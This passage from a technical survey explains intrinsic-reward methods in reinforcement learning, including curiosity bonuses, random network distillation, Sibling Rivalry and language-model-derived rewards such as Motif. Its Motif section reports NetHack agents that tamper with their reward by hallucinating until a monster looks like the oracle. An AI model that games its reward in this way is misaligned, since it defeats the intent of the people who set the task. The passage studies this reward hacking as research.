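Suppose cell 0 of the six-cell corridor contains a coin that flips after every step, and the agent can see it only from there. The model predicts each flip as a number, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. A step left from cell 0 keeps the agent in cell 0, so it can watch the coin forever. With γ = 0.9, watching is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 times the weight the programmer gives the bonus. Once the corridor is familiar, walking to the goal earns only the task reward, worth 0.656. At any weight above about 0.26, the best policy under the combined reward is to stay with the coin.

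A count bonus would fade here, because the agent would soon have seen cell 0 many times with heads and many times with tails. But the prediction error stays at 0.25 however long training lasts.

Schmidhuber's remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the fall in the error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching the coin, because the error is 0.25 both before and after training on another flip, and none for a room the model already predicts well. It is rewarded only for events that the model is still learning to predict, and researchers call this reward learning progress. Learning progress is hard to measure because the program has to work out how much each new observation improved a large neural network. Pathak's group wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this.

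Many researchers therefore kept the raw error and tried to choose better things to predict. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, Levine and Abbeel, 2015) tested such a bonus on 14 Atari games. The bonus generally sped up learning, but it lowered the score in Q\*bert, where the background changes colour. The model could not adapt quickly to the new colours, so almost every state earned about the same bonus.

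### Predicting what the agent affects

Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The leaves are hard to predict, but they don't matter to the agent. A car driven by someone else is also outside the agent's control, but it can hit the agent. A good model would keep track of the car and ignore the leaves.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works in four steps:

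1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each screen *s* into a list of 288 numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder and the inverse model train together, so the encoder learns to record whatever helps with the guess. Leaves don't help, and the encoder has no reason to record them.
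3. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.
4. The bonus is (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖², where η sets its size.

The features can leave out too much. The encoder may also ignore the other driver's car, because the car provides little information about which action the agent took.

The main test was a nine-room maze in the game Doom, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When they started 270 steps from the vest, agents without a bonus never learned to find it, while agents with the module always did. Agents that predicted raw pixels did about as well as those with the module. From 350 steps away, the pixel-predicting agents also failed, and agents with the module succeeded in 66% of runs, though Pathak's group made only three runs of each method. Replacing the bonus with random numbers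 did not work at all, so the module did more than make the agent's behaviour more random.

Pathak's group tested the effect of noise by filling 40% of the image with white noise and starting the agent 270 steps away. The agent with the module still achieved a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent did much worse than before. But the agent's actions didn't affect this noise, and the module was built to handle noise of that kind.

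### The television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents using features from an inverse model scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although they were never rewarded for points. In Breakout, hitting more bricks produces new patterns that are harder to predict, and losing sends the agent back to a familiar screen. Burda's group suggested that game designers tend to put points where there are new things to see. Where they don't, the bonus can mislead the agent, and in a few games the agents did worse than random play.

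Burda's group had not seen randomness cause trouble in these games, so they built a maze to test whether it could. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With this reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. With a prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

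They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed "drastically", both with inverse-model features and with features from an untrained random network. Burda's group published learning curves but didn't give a number for the slowdown. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. As the coin example suggests, this may be because an agent that has found the goal stays with a distractor only if the weighted bonus is worth more than the task reward.

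The inverse model fails here because the agent controls the television. A change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so the inverse model can identify the action more easily if the encoder records what is on the screen. The forward model then has to predict a random picture.

### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the next state from the prediction problem. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks, a target and a predictor. The target has random weights that never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no meaning but are always the same for the same screen. The predictor is trained to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits. The bonus for a screen is the squared distance between the two networks' outputs.

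In the corridor, cell 0 with heads and cell 0 with tails are two different screens. The target gives each screen a fixed output, so the predictor soon learns both and the bonus disappears, even though nobody can predict which screen will come next.

RND relies on neural networks making larger errors on inputs unlike those they trained on. Burda's group tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros and a second digit, then measuring its error on new images of the second digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so it behaved roughly like a count that also covers similar images. The bonus would disappear on new screens if the predictor learned to copy the target everywhere. Burda's group took the digit test as evidence that this does not happen with ordinary training methods, but later work found cases where it does.

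The agent learned two value estimates, V_E for the game's points and V_I for the bonus, and used their sum. Keeping the estimates separate meant that V_I could include bonuses from later games, so that the agent would not become too cautious about risky manoeuvres, while V_E counted only points from the current game. If V_E also included later games, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again.

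Separate estimates also allow separate discount factors. Burda's group used 0.999 for points and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 but less than 1% at 0.99, which matters in a game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Raising the discount factor for points greatly improved scores, but raising it for the bonus as well made them worse. When both rewards stopped at the end of the game and had the same discount factor, two estimates were no better than one.

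The method also needs to normalise the bonus and the pixels. Prediction errors differ in size between games and between stages of training, so the program divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns. It also subtracts each pixel's running mean, divides by its running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The target can't adjust its weights to a game's brightness, so without this step its outputs might hardly differ between screens.

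### Scores on six hard games

Burda's group trained most of their agents for about two billion frames. They compared RND, which used the learning algorithm PPO, with PPO without a bonus and with a version whose predictor used the current screen and action to predict random features of the *next* screen. The table gives average final scores.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-screen prediction | Average human |
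|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND clearly beat PPO without a bonus in three of the six games. In one long run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent visited all 24 rooms of the first level and completed the level once, with a best score of 17,500. One agent that received none of the game's points still found 21 rooms.

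In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that predicted the next screen ran into the noisy television problem and ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The game repeated the previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Near a doorway, the model couldn't predict whether one more step would take the agent into the next room, so crossing the doorway always produced an error.

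Once RND agents had collected the points they knew how to get, they often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda's group suggested that they did this because such moments are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The bonus also did little to help with long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and the last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys instead of using them for immediate rewards. RND agents managed this only occasionally.

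These scores are now out of date. Another weakness was that an agent has no reason to return to a state once it is no longer novel. *Never Give Up* (2020) addressed this by combining an RND bonus, which fades over the whole of training, with a novelty bonus that restarts in each episode. Agent57, which DeepMind built on that method, passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set in 2020. *Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023) completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge by training the target network as well as the predictor. In 2026 researchers still use the game, mainly to compare bonuses.

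### Which errors persist under noise

Burda's group lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best fit. Only a shortage of examples means that a state is new. Using a random network as the prediction target rules out randomness, because the network always gives the same output for the same input. It also rules out too simple a model, because the predictor can have the same design as the target.

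The table applies this reasoning to three sources of noise. "Persists" means that the agent can go on earning the bonus indefinitely.

| What earns the bonus | Coin the agent can only watch | Television with a few channels that the agent switches at random | White noise the agent can only watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the next screen's pixels | persists | persists | persists |
| Error in the next inverse-model features | little or none | persists | little or none |
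| Error in random features of the next screen | persists | persists | persists |
| Error in copying a random network (RND) | fades | fades | may persist |
| Learning progress | none once learned | none once learned | none |

White noise is harder for RND than the coin because the same screen never repeats. The target's output for each screen is still fixed, but the predictor has to match it on screens it has never seen. If the target responds strongly to the noise and the predictor can't learn that response, the bonus stays high. So RND removes the reward for uncertainty about what comes next, but it can still reward an endless supply of new images. Rewarding learning progress avoids both problems in principle, though Burda's group judged it computationally demanding and hard to scale up.

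### Do the gains carry over?

Papers that introduced a new bonus also tended to change the learning algorithm, train for longer or both, so it was hard to tell which change had raised the scores. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested bonuses including pseudo-counts, Pathak's curiosity module and RND on the same agent, Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, and compared them with plain ε-greedy exploration. They trained every version for 200 million frames and tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

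The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where ε-greedy did poorly and the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. But the pseudo-count bonus from 2016 reached about 5,000, as much as the newer bonuses. Each method scored higher than its inventors had reported, which Taïga's group attributed mostly to the stronger learning algorithm.

In five of the other six hard games, the bonuses did only about as well as ε-greedy, and in the sixth, Gravitar, ε-greedy scored clearly higher. Researchers had called these games hard because DQN with ε-greedy failed at them. Taïga's group suggested that later progress may have come more from better credit assignment than from better exploration. In games where exploration is easy, pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but Seaquest, while RND and the curiosity module only matched ε-greedy.

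Taïga's group tested only RND's bonus, without the separate value estimates and other techniques that Burda's group used, and trained for about a tenth as long. Tuning on a single game may also have put the bonuses at a disadvantage in others. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods In The Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), the longer version of the paper, answers part of this objection. The conclusions held when Taïga's group tuned the bonuses on easy games, and training for a billion frames did not help on the hard ones. Agents still needed a bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, but a high score in that game is weak evidence of how a bonus will do in another.

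### Bonuses that vanish too early

RND can also give too small a bonus for states the agent has never visited, which is the opposite of the noisy television problem. Pecháč and colleagues found that the bonus shrinks as the predictor improves and that it barely changes in response to small changes on the screen.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, studied how unevenly RND spreads its bonus over states at the start of training and after many updates. They replaced the single target with several random networks, ten in one typical set-up, and trained the predictor on a randomly chosen one each time. If the predictor averaged the *n* outputs it had drawn for a state, the variance of that average around the true mean would shrink as 1/n. The program can therefore use this variance to estimate *n*, and part of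 the new bonus is close to 1/√n, the classic count bonus. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) takes a similar approach, drawing the target's output from a normal distribution.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, examined why the bonus vanishes. They trained RND on points arranged in a ring and found that the empty middle received about as little bonus as the ring itself, because the predictor matched the target there even without training data from the middle.

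For example, suppose a state is a single number, and the agent has visited states 0 and 4 but not 2. The predictor fills the gap with a straight line. If the target is a slow wave, √2 cos(πx/40), the line almost matches it, and the bonus at state 2 is 0.0003. If the target is a faster wave, √2 cos(πx/2), it equals √2 at both visited states but −√2 at state 2. The line predicts √2 there, so the bonus is 8.

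Jeong and colleagues express the same idea with a formula. They treat the target as a sum of patterns, from smooth ones that the predictor learns easily to irregular ones that it hardly learns. On the training data, the error that remains in pattern *i* is proportional to

(λ/(λᵢ + λ))² × qᵢ,

where λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, qᵢ measures how much of it the target contains, and λ is a small constant that limits how closely the predictor fits the data. With λ = 0.1, an easy pattern with λᵢ = 10 keeps 0.01% of its strength as error, while a hard one with λᵢ = 0.01 keeps 83%. A lasting bonus therefore requires a target that contains hard patterns. In standard RND, the two networks usually have the same design, so the target consists mostly of patterns that the predictor finds easy. The analysis assumes idealised, very wide networks, and λ is a mathematical convenience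 that standard RND lacks.

The repair, RFF-RND, replaces RND's target network with random cosine waves. Each output is √2 cos(ω·x + b), where the program draws the frequencies ω and the shift *b* at random and then fixes them. A smaller bandwidth setting, α, gives higher frequencies. The rest of RND is unchanged, and the new target takes less computation.

Jeong's group compared RFF-RND with PPO alone, standard RND and Yang's version on four Atari games and four simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. In Montezuma's Revenge, RFF-RND was still improving when the other methods had levelled off. It learned earlier in Venture and Freeway, and did about as well as the other RND methods in Frogger. It was the only method to reach 80% success at pushing an object to a target within the training budget, but in a sliding task all the methods ended with similar results. The Atari results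 are learning curves without a table of final scores. Jeong's group also chose the bandwidth, a setting that standard RND doesn't have, separately for each Atari game.

They also used the error as a penalty for unfamiliar actions when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Across 18 datasets of simulated walking and running, their method averaged 87.8, against 85.9 for Yang's method and 82.5 for standard RND. A separate study supports the choice of waves. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty estimates built on ordinary random networks collapsed in the gaps between data points, while those built on random waves grew with distance from the data.

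Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that faster waves make the noisy television problem worse. They calculate the average similarity between the target's outputs for two noisy views of the same state. If ten inputs carry noise and the bandwidth equals the noise's standard deviation, the similarity is 0.004 on a scale where 1 means identical, so a familiar state can look new each time. A bandwidth ten times larger raises the similarity to 0.91, but may also hide real differences between states. They suggest using a large bandwidth only for the noisy inputs, but this requires knowing which inputs are noisy.

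## Rewards built from known subgoals and distances: h-DQN and Sibling Rivalry

An agent with a novelty bonus explores in every direction, including useless ones. h-DQN and Sibling Rivalry, both of which Devidze counts as agent-driven design, narrow the search with knowledge that a person supplies. h-DQN builds rewards from a list of objects, and Sibling Rivalry from a measure of distance.

### Paying the agent to reach an object

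In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) split the agent into two levels. The upper level, the meta-controller, receives the screen image and picks a subgoal, such as a ladder. The lower level, the controller, chooses individual moves until the game character reaches the ladder or the episode ends. If the episode hasn't ended, the meta-controller then picks another subgoal.

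Each level is a Q-learner with its own reward. A component called the internal critic checks whether the figure has reached the subgoal and, if so, rewards the controller. The meta-controller never receives this reward. It learns only from the task reward that comes in while the controller pursues the subgoal, and it moves its estimate for choosing subgoal *g* in state *s* towards

(task reward collected on the way) + γ × (best estimate in the state where the controller stopped).

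The meta-controller's discount applies once per subgoal instead of once per move, so a reward many moves away may be only two or three choices away.

Kulkarni's group first tried this on a row of six states, with the agent starting in state 2. A step left always works, but a step right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The episode ends in state 1, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited state 6 and 0.01 if it hasn't. Ordinary Q-learning learned to go straight to state 1. The two-level agent, which could choose any state as a subgoal, averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to go right reaches state 6 in only one episode in five.

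For Montezuma's Revenge, Kulkarni's group had to supply more by hand. They built an object detector to pick out candidate subgoals on the screen, such as the key, the doors and the ladders, and defined success as the figure reaching the chosen object. The program marked that object's position on an extra image for the controller. The agent had to learn how to reach each object and in what order to visit them.

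For about 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller picked subgoals at random so that the controller could practise. Both levels then trained together for about 2 million more. By the end, the agent earned about 400 points per episode, 100 for the key and 300 for opening a door. DQN scored 0, and the best earlier system Kulkarni's group cited averaged 4.16.

This was a large gain in 2016, but it amounts to solving the first room. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that the player must collect three of the four keys and visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms to finish the first level. Bellemare's pseudo-count agent, also from 2016, visited 15 rooms without an object detector, though it trained for longer.

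h-DQN keeps the two rewards apart, which reduces the risk that rewards for subgoals will change the best policy. The controller would earn a reward each time it returned to the same ladder, but the meta-controller would earn nothing, so it has no lasting reason to keep choosing the ladder. The drawback is that the agent can only carry out plans made up of "reach this object" steps. Kulkarni and colleagues also list what the agent would need to play the whole game, including a way to discover objects by itself, a short-term memory and the ability to drop a subgoal halfway.

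### Finding subgoals in the agent's own experience

Later researchers tried to do without the hand-built list. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps the two levels but has the program search the agent's recent experience for outliers, such as a step with an unusually large reward or a sudden change of screen when the figure enters a new room. Each outlier becomes a subgoal. The program then sorts the remaining experience into clusters and makes the centre of each cluster a subgoal too. *Efficient Exploration through Intrinsic Motivation Learning for Unsupervised Subgoal Discovery* (2019) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, clustering identified ladders, platforms and the rope.

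*Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes another common strategy, which is to look for bottlenecks: states, such as doorways, that lie on many successful attempts but few unsuccessful ones. An agent can't make that comparison until it has succeeded a few times, so this strategy is least useful when the task reward is sparsest.

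### How closeness to the goal leads to a wall

If the task is to reach a location, a distance measure can replace the list of objects. The program usually needs one anyway, because it counts an attempt as a success when the distance *d* between the agent's state *s* and the goal *g* is at most some threshold δ. The same measure can provide a reward at the end of each episode, which is 1 if the agent ends within δ of the goal and −d(s, g) otherwise.

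Consider a corridor of 11 cells bent into a U, where # marks a wall:

```
10   9   8   7   6
 #   #   #   #   5
 0   1   2   3   4
```

Neighbouring cells are one unit apart, and *d* is the straight-line distance. The agent starts in cell 2, at a distance of 2.83 from the goal in cell 10. If it walks left into the dead end at cell 0, the distance falls to 2. If it takes the correct route, the distance rises to 4.47 at cell 4 and doesn't drop below 2 until cell 9.

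An agent that changes its behaviour a little at a time will end its episodes further and further left, because each move left gives a higher reward, until it ends every episode in cell 0. The right policy still earns the highest reward, unlike in the circling bicycle example, because only the goal gives a reward above 0. But ending in cell 0 is a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward, so the agent never finds the better policy. Potential-based shaping with −d as the potential would keep the best policy unchanged, but it would also reward the first steps towards the dead end.

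### Two attempts that push each other away

If a person knew about the dead end, they could add a reward for ending far from it. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, found a way to locate such traps from the agent's own behaviour. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, repeats four steps:

1. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, the same start and the same goal.
2. The program recomputes the reward of each attempt, using the end point of the other attempt as an anti-goal ḡ, a place to avoid.
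3. The attempt that ended further from the goal always goes into the training data. The closer attempt goes in only if it reached the goal or if the two end points are within a distance ε of each other.
4. A standard learning algorithm, such as PPO, updates the policy.

The recomputed reward is 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and otherwise

min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)].

An attempt that misses the goal therefore gets a negative reward only if it ends closer to the anti-goal than to the goal. The table compares the two rewards in the U-shaped maze when the other attempt ended in cell 0.

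| Attempt ends in | Distance reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0, the dead end | −2 | −2 |
| Cell 2, the start | −2.83 | −0.83 |
| Cell 4 | −4.47 | −0.47 |
| Cell 5 | −4.12 | 0 |
| Cell 7 | −3 | 0 |
| Cell 10, the goal | 1 | 1 |

The dead end now has the lowest reward, and the reward rises along the lower arm instead of falling. If the policy settles on cell 0, both attempts end there and each serves as the other's anti-goal. Both then get −2, so almost any change is an improvement.

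Suppose one attempt ends in cell 0 and the other in cell 3. Under the new reward, the attempt in cell 3 gets −3.61 + 3 = −0.61 and the one in cell 0 gets min(0, −2 + 3) = 0. Training on both would therefore teach the agent to prefer the dead end again. With a small ε, the program prevents this by leaving out the attempt that ended in cell 0.

The true goal stays where it was. Reaching it pays 1 wherever the other attempt ended, and because of the cap at 0, no other end point can pay more than 0. As the agent learns to reach the goal, failures become rare and the reward approaches the original task reward. (If no policy can reach the goal every time, the penalties for failed attempts could still decide between two imperfect policies.)

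Trott and colleagues offer their explanation of why the method escapes local optima as a hypothesis, not a proof that learning converges. They show that if an agent were rewarded only for ending closer to the goal than its sibling, training would favour attempts that are more often the closer of a pair than the further one. The closer attempt's end point is therefore a reasonable guess at where a distance reward would take the policy.

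### Mazes, an ant and a building task

In the main test, the agent had 50 steps to get from one corner of a 10 × 10 maze to the opposite one. It knew only its own coordinates and those of the goal, and couldn't see the walls. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant had to walk around a U-shaped maze within 500 steps. Its controller had two levels, and the upper one set a nearby position as a subgoal every 20 steps. Trott's group compared Sibling Rivalry with a plain distance reward and with methods that learn from the task reward, either alone or with an exploration bonus. The table shows how many of five runs found the goal.

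| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction-error bonus (Pathak's curiosity module) | 1 | 2 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 1 | 3 |
| Random network distillation | 0 | not reported |

With the distance reward, the agent in the point maze always ended up in a corridor along the top. In the ant maze, three runs of hindsight relabelling found the goal, but none reached it reliably.

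The ant test was difficult for hindsight relabelling, which learns to reach distant goals by first reaching near ones. Earlier versions of this maze had goals throughout, but Trott's group placed them only at the far end. They acknowledge that spreading the goals out makes the task considerably easier, and say they didn't want to assume that a task would come with such convenient goals.

They also tried an exploration reward that counted how many regions of the maze the agent visited in an episode. With this reward, the agent reached the goal slightly sooner than with Sibling Rivalry but solved the mazes less consistently, since an agent can visit many regions without reaching the goal.

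A distance reward can also fail where there are no walls. In another task, the agent moved around a 13 × 13 grid and switched cells on or off to copy a pattern, and the distance was the number of cells that differed from the pattern. An untrained agent switches cells at random, which usually makes the match worse, so the agent with the distance reward soon learned never to switch a cell. Sibling Rivalry solved this task, but hindsight relabelling also solved it quickly, so the distance reward was not essential here.

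The last task was to build a target structure in Minecraft from a first-person view, using up to 34 blocks and 100 steps. The agent trained on the plain distance reward learned to stop placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build accurately and often matched the target exactly. Trott's group did not run the other methods on this task because of the computation required.

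### What happens when the distance misleads

Sibling Rivalry needs a distance measure, complete episodes and control over the start and goal, so that two attempts can share both. The shared start mattered less than the other requirements. When Trott's group drew the two starting positions independently, the agent learned faster in the point maze and about as fast in the pattern task. They caution that the result might differ where the local optimum depends on the starting position.

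The method also needs a suitable ε. Trott's group tried values from 0 to 10 in the point maze. When ε was too low, the program left out most of the closer attempts, and the agent wandered and made slow progress. When ε was too high, the agent trained on nearly all of them and got stuck in the top corridor again. The group used an ε of 5 in the point maze, 10 in the ant maze and no limit in the pattern task.

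The choice of ε matters more as the distance becomes more misleading. Trott's group compared straight corridors, where getting closer is always right, with U-shaped mazes of different lengths. The agent solved the longest corridor at every setting they tested. In the longest U, where almost every position was further from the goal than the dead end was, success depended strongly on choosing ε carefully. The formula suggests that this is partly because the reward gives the agent little guidance far from the dead end. If the arms of the example maze were 21 cells long and the sibling had ended in cell 0, the reward would rise by 1.17 over the first two steps out of the dead end but by only 0.1 between cells 10 and 20.

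### Measuring distance in steps

The trap disappears if the distance is the number of steps the agent still needs to reach the goal. Cell 0 of the U is 10 steps from the goal and cell 4 is 6 steps away, so each step right shortens the distance. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) describes this distance as a quasimetric. It can differ by direction, since jumping off a ledge can be quicker than climbing back, but going through a third place is never shorter than the best route. In an environment without randomness or discounting, where each step has a reward of -1, the distance is exactly the negative of the optimal value function, so the agent has to estimate it from experience.

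The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers distance in time a better-grounded reward than distance in space. The agent LEXA uses distance in time directly. It trains a network to predict how many steps separate two states in imagined attempts, and its reward is the negative of that prediction (*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, 2026).

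*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) also learns distances in time, using every attempt the agent makes. If the agent passed through one place 40 steps after passing through another, that pair gets a distance of 40, even if the agent was heading somewhere else. For pairs that no attempt has connected, training pushes the distance up to at least about 1,000 steps. In an ant maze with the goal behind a wall, the learned distance tracked the number of steps the ant still needed. Without these two training rules, it partly tracked the straight-line distance through the wall.

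After 100 million steps of training, the agent reached the goal in 98% to 99% of test episodes in four ant mazes, while three competing methods reached it in 34% to 92%. But when Bohlinger and Peters had the policy follow the learned distance directly, it didn't learn at all. The distance is based only on attempts that reached the goal, so two actions that each take 200 steps when they work get the same distance, even if one works 90% of the time and the other 10%. ChronoSRL therefore uses the distance only to train the network's internal representation, and the policy maximises separate predictions of when the agent will arrive and how long it will stay.

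The learned distance also reflects what the agent can currently do, so it may be much longer than the shortest route. The method failed on tasks where a robot arm had to move an object, because the object rarely moved during early attempts and the agent had almost no examples of progress to learn from.

### Choosing subgoals by learned distance

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, use learned distances to choose subgoals, which replaces both kinds of knowledge that a person supplied in the older methods. The agent picks each subgoal *g* from the states it has already reached. With s₀ as the start and g\* as the final goal, it picks the state with the highest score

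α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g\*) + βσ(g, g\*)].

V estimates the value of trying to get from the first state to the second, and is higher when the trip takes fewer steps. The agent trains several networks to estimate it, and σ measures how much they disagree. The first bracket favours subgoals that the agent can reach but hasn't mastered, and the second favours those that seem close to the final goal or whose distance from it is still uncertain. The program adjusts α so that the agent reaches about half of its subgoals. In the U-shaped maze, accurate estimates would make cell 6, which is 4 steps from the goal, look more relevant than cell 0, although cell 0 is closer in a straight line.

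The second bracket matters most when there are many directions to explore. In randomly generated mazes of two to six dimensions, DISCOVER succeeded in every setting within 50 million steps, while methods that chose subgoals without regard to the final goal failed above three dimensions. Standard methods without subgoals, including one with a curiosity bonus, failed even on the easier versions of the maze and robot-arm tasks.

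An agent may not always need subgoals. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), the agent pursued the same difficult final goal in every episode and learned four maze and robot-arm tasks without hand-made rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. But when Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested an agent that always aimed for the final goal, using a different learning algorithm, it did worse than DISCOVER.

They also tested whether a distance supplied by a person would still help. In the harder ant maze, they replaced V(g, g\*) with the straight-line distance, and the agent explored only marginally faster than with its own estimates. A person still had to specify the goal and how to test whether the agent had reached it.

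## Rewards drawn from a language model's knowledge: Motif, Eureka and the Reward Design Agent

h-DQN depends on a list of useful objects and Sibling Rivalry on a measure of distance, and a person has to prepare each of them for the task at hand. A large language model can provide similar knowledge for many tasks, because its training text describes what keys, doors and staircases are for. Researchers draw on this knowledge in two ways. The language model can judge the agent's experience, so that the agent earns more for events that look like progress, or it can write the reward as a program.

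### Comparing messages in NetHack

In the game NetHack, the player descends through a dungeon full of monsters, and the game generates a new dungeon every time. Novelty bonuses help little because there is far more to explore than an agent can cover. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to pick out the events worth seeking.

About 10% to 20% of NetHack's screens include a short text message, such as "The door opens." Motif treats these messages as captions for the agent's experience and turns them into a reward in three stages:

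1. Klissarov's group recorded the games of agents at different stages of training. They drew pairs of messages from the recordings and asked Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which message was better for the player. Llama could also choose neither.
2. They trained a small neural network, the reward model, to give each message a number *r* that agrees with Llama's choices.
3. A new agent played the game and learned from this reward, either alone or added to the task reward.

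The reward model estimates the probability that Llama prefers message *a* to message *b* as

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If r(a) is 1.5 and r(b) is −0.5, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that Llama chooses *a*. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to Llama's actual choice. It is 0.13 if Llama chose *a* and 2.13 if Llama chose *b*, so a wrong prediction changes r(a) and r(b) much more than a right one. When Llama chooses neither, training pulls r(a) and r(b) together.

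Before an agent uses the reward, the program sets every *r* below a threshold to zero, which removes some of the noise from Llama's mistakes. It then divides the rest by N^β, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. If β = 2, a message earns a ninth as much the third time as the first. Without this division, an agent might earn reward indefinitely by opening and closing the same door.

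### Outscoring agents trained on the score

Agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the game score itself. Training on the sum of the two rewards raised the score further.

The agents' behaviour helps explain this. The game gives points for reaching new levels and collecting gold, so agents trained on the score hurried downwards and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards used those fighting skills to go deeper, though this shortened their lives.

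Klissarov's group also points out that Llama's preferences favor events like opening a door, which has little value in itself but leads to new rooms. A novelty bonus rewards the agent only after it enters a new room, and the agent must then learn that opening the door made this possible. Motif rewards the agent for opening the door itself. In this respect its reward resembles a value function, and it eases both credit assignment and exploration.

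The advantage was clearest in tasks with a sparse reward. Two of them rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or the fourth dungeon level. Agents trained on the task reward never succeeded, with or without an RND bonus, whereas Motif's agents made significant progress even without the task reward. In the easiest task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate.

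The quality of the reward depends on the language model's knowledge and the information in the prompt. Larger versions of Llama 2 produced more successful agents. Adding a single sentence of hints about good play also raised the score, and a prompt favoring agents that engage in combat increased kills by 150%. But the language model must have information about the task or be able to infer it. When *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tested Motif in an environment where the prompt did not state the task, the reward model predicted the language model's preferences with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance.

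### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The hardest sparse task rewarded the agent for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. Motif's agents, trained with both rewards, succeeded in about 30% of games. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

However, the agents almost never went past the first level. They survived for thousands of steps until they met a yellow mould, then killed it and ate its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agents stayed near a monster without attacking it until it looked like the oracle. The environment then gave the reward, because it checks whether a nearby character appears to be the oracle.

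The agents had raised their reward by changing an input to the process that computes it, which is a form of reward tampering. The loophole was in the task reward, which people had written, but agents trained on that reward alone did not find it. Agents also trained on Motif's reward had learned to survive and fight well enough to exploit it. Klissarov's group calls this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unwanted behaviour when added together.

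The behaviour also depended on the wording of the prompt. After the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference to agents playing for the score, so a test on that task would not have revealed the problem.

### Building the reward while the agent learns

Motif's recordings came from agents that had trained on the game score for a billion steps, so even its results on sparse tasks depended on that dense reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed this dependence with ONI, a system that sends messages from the agent's own games to a language model during training and updates the reward as the answers come back.

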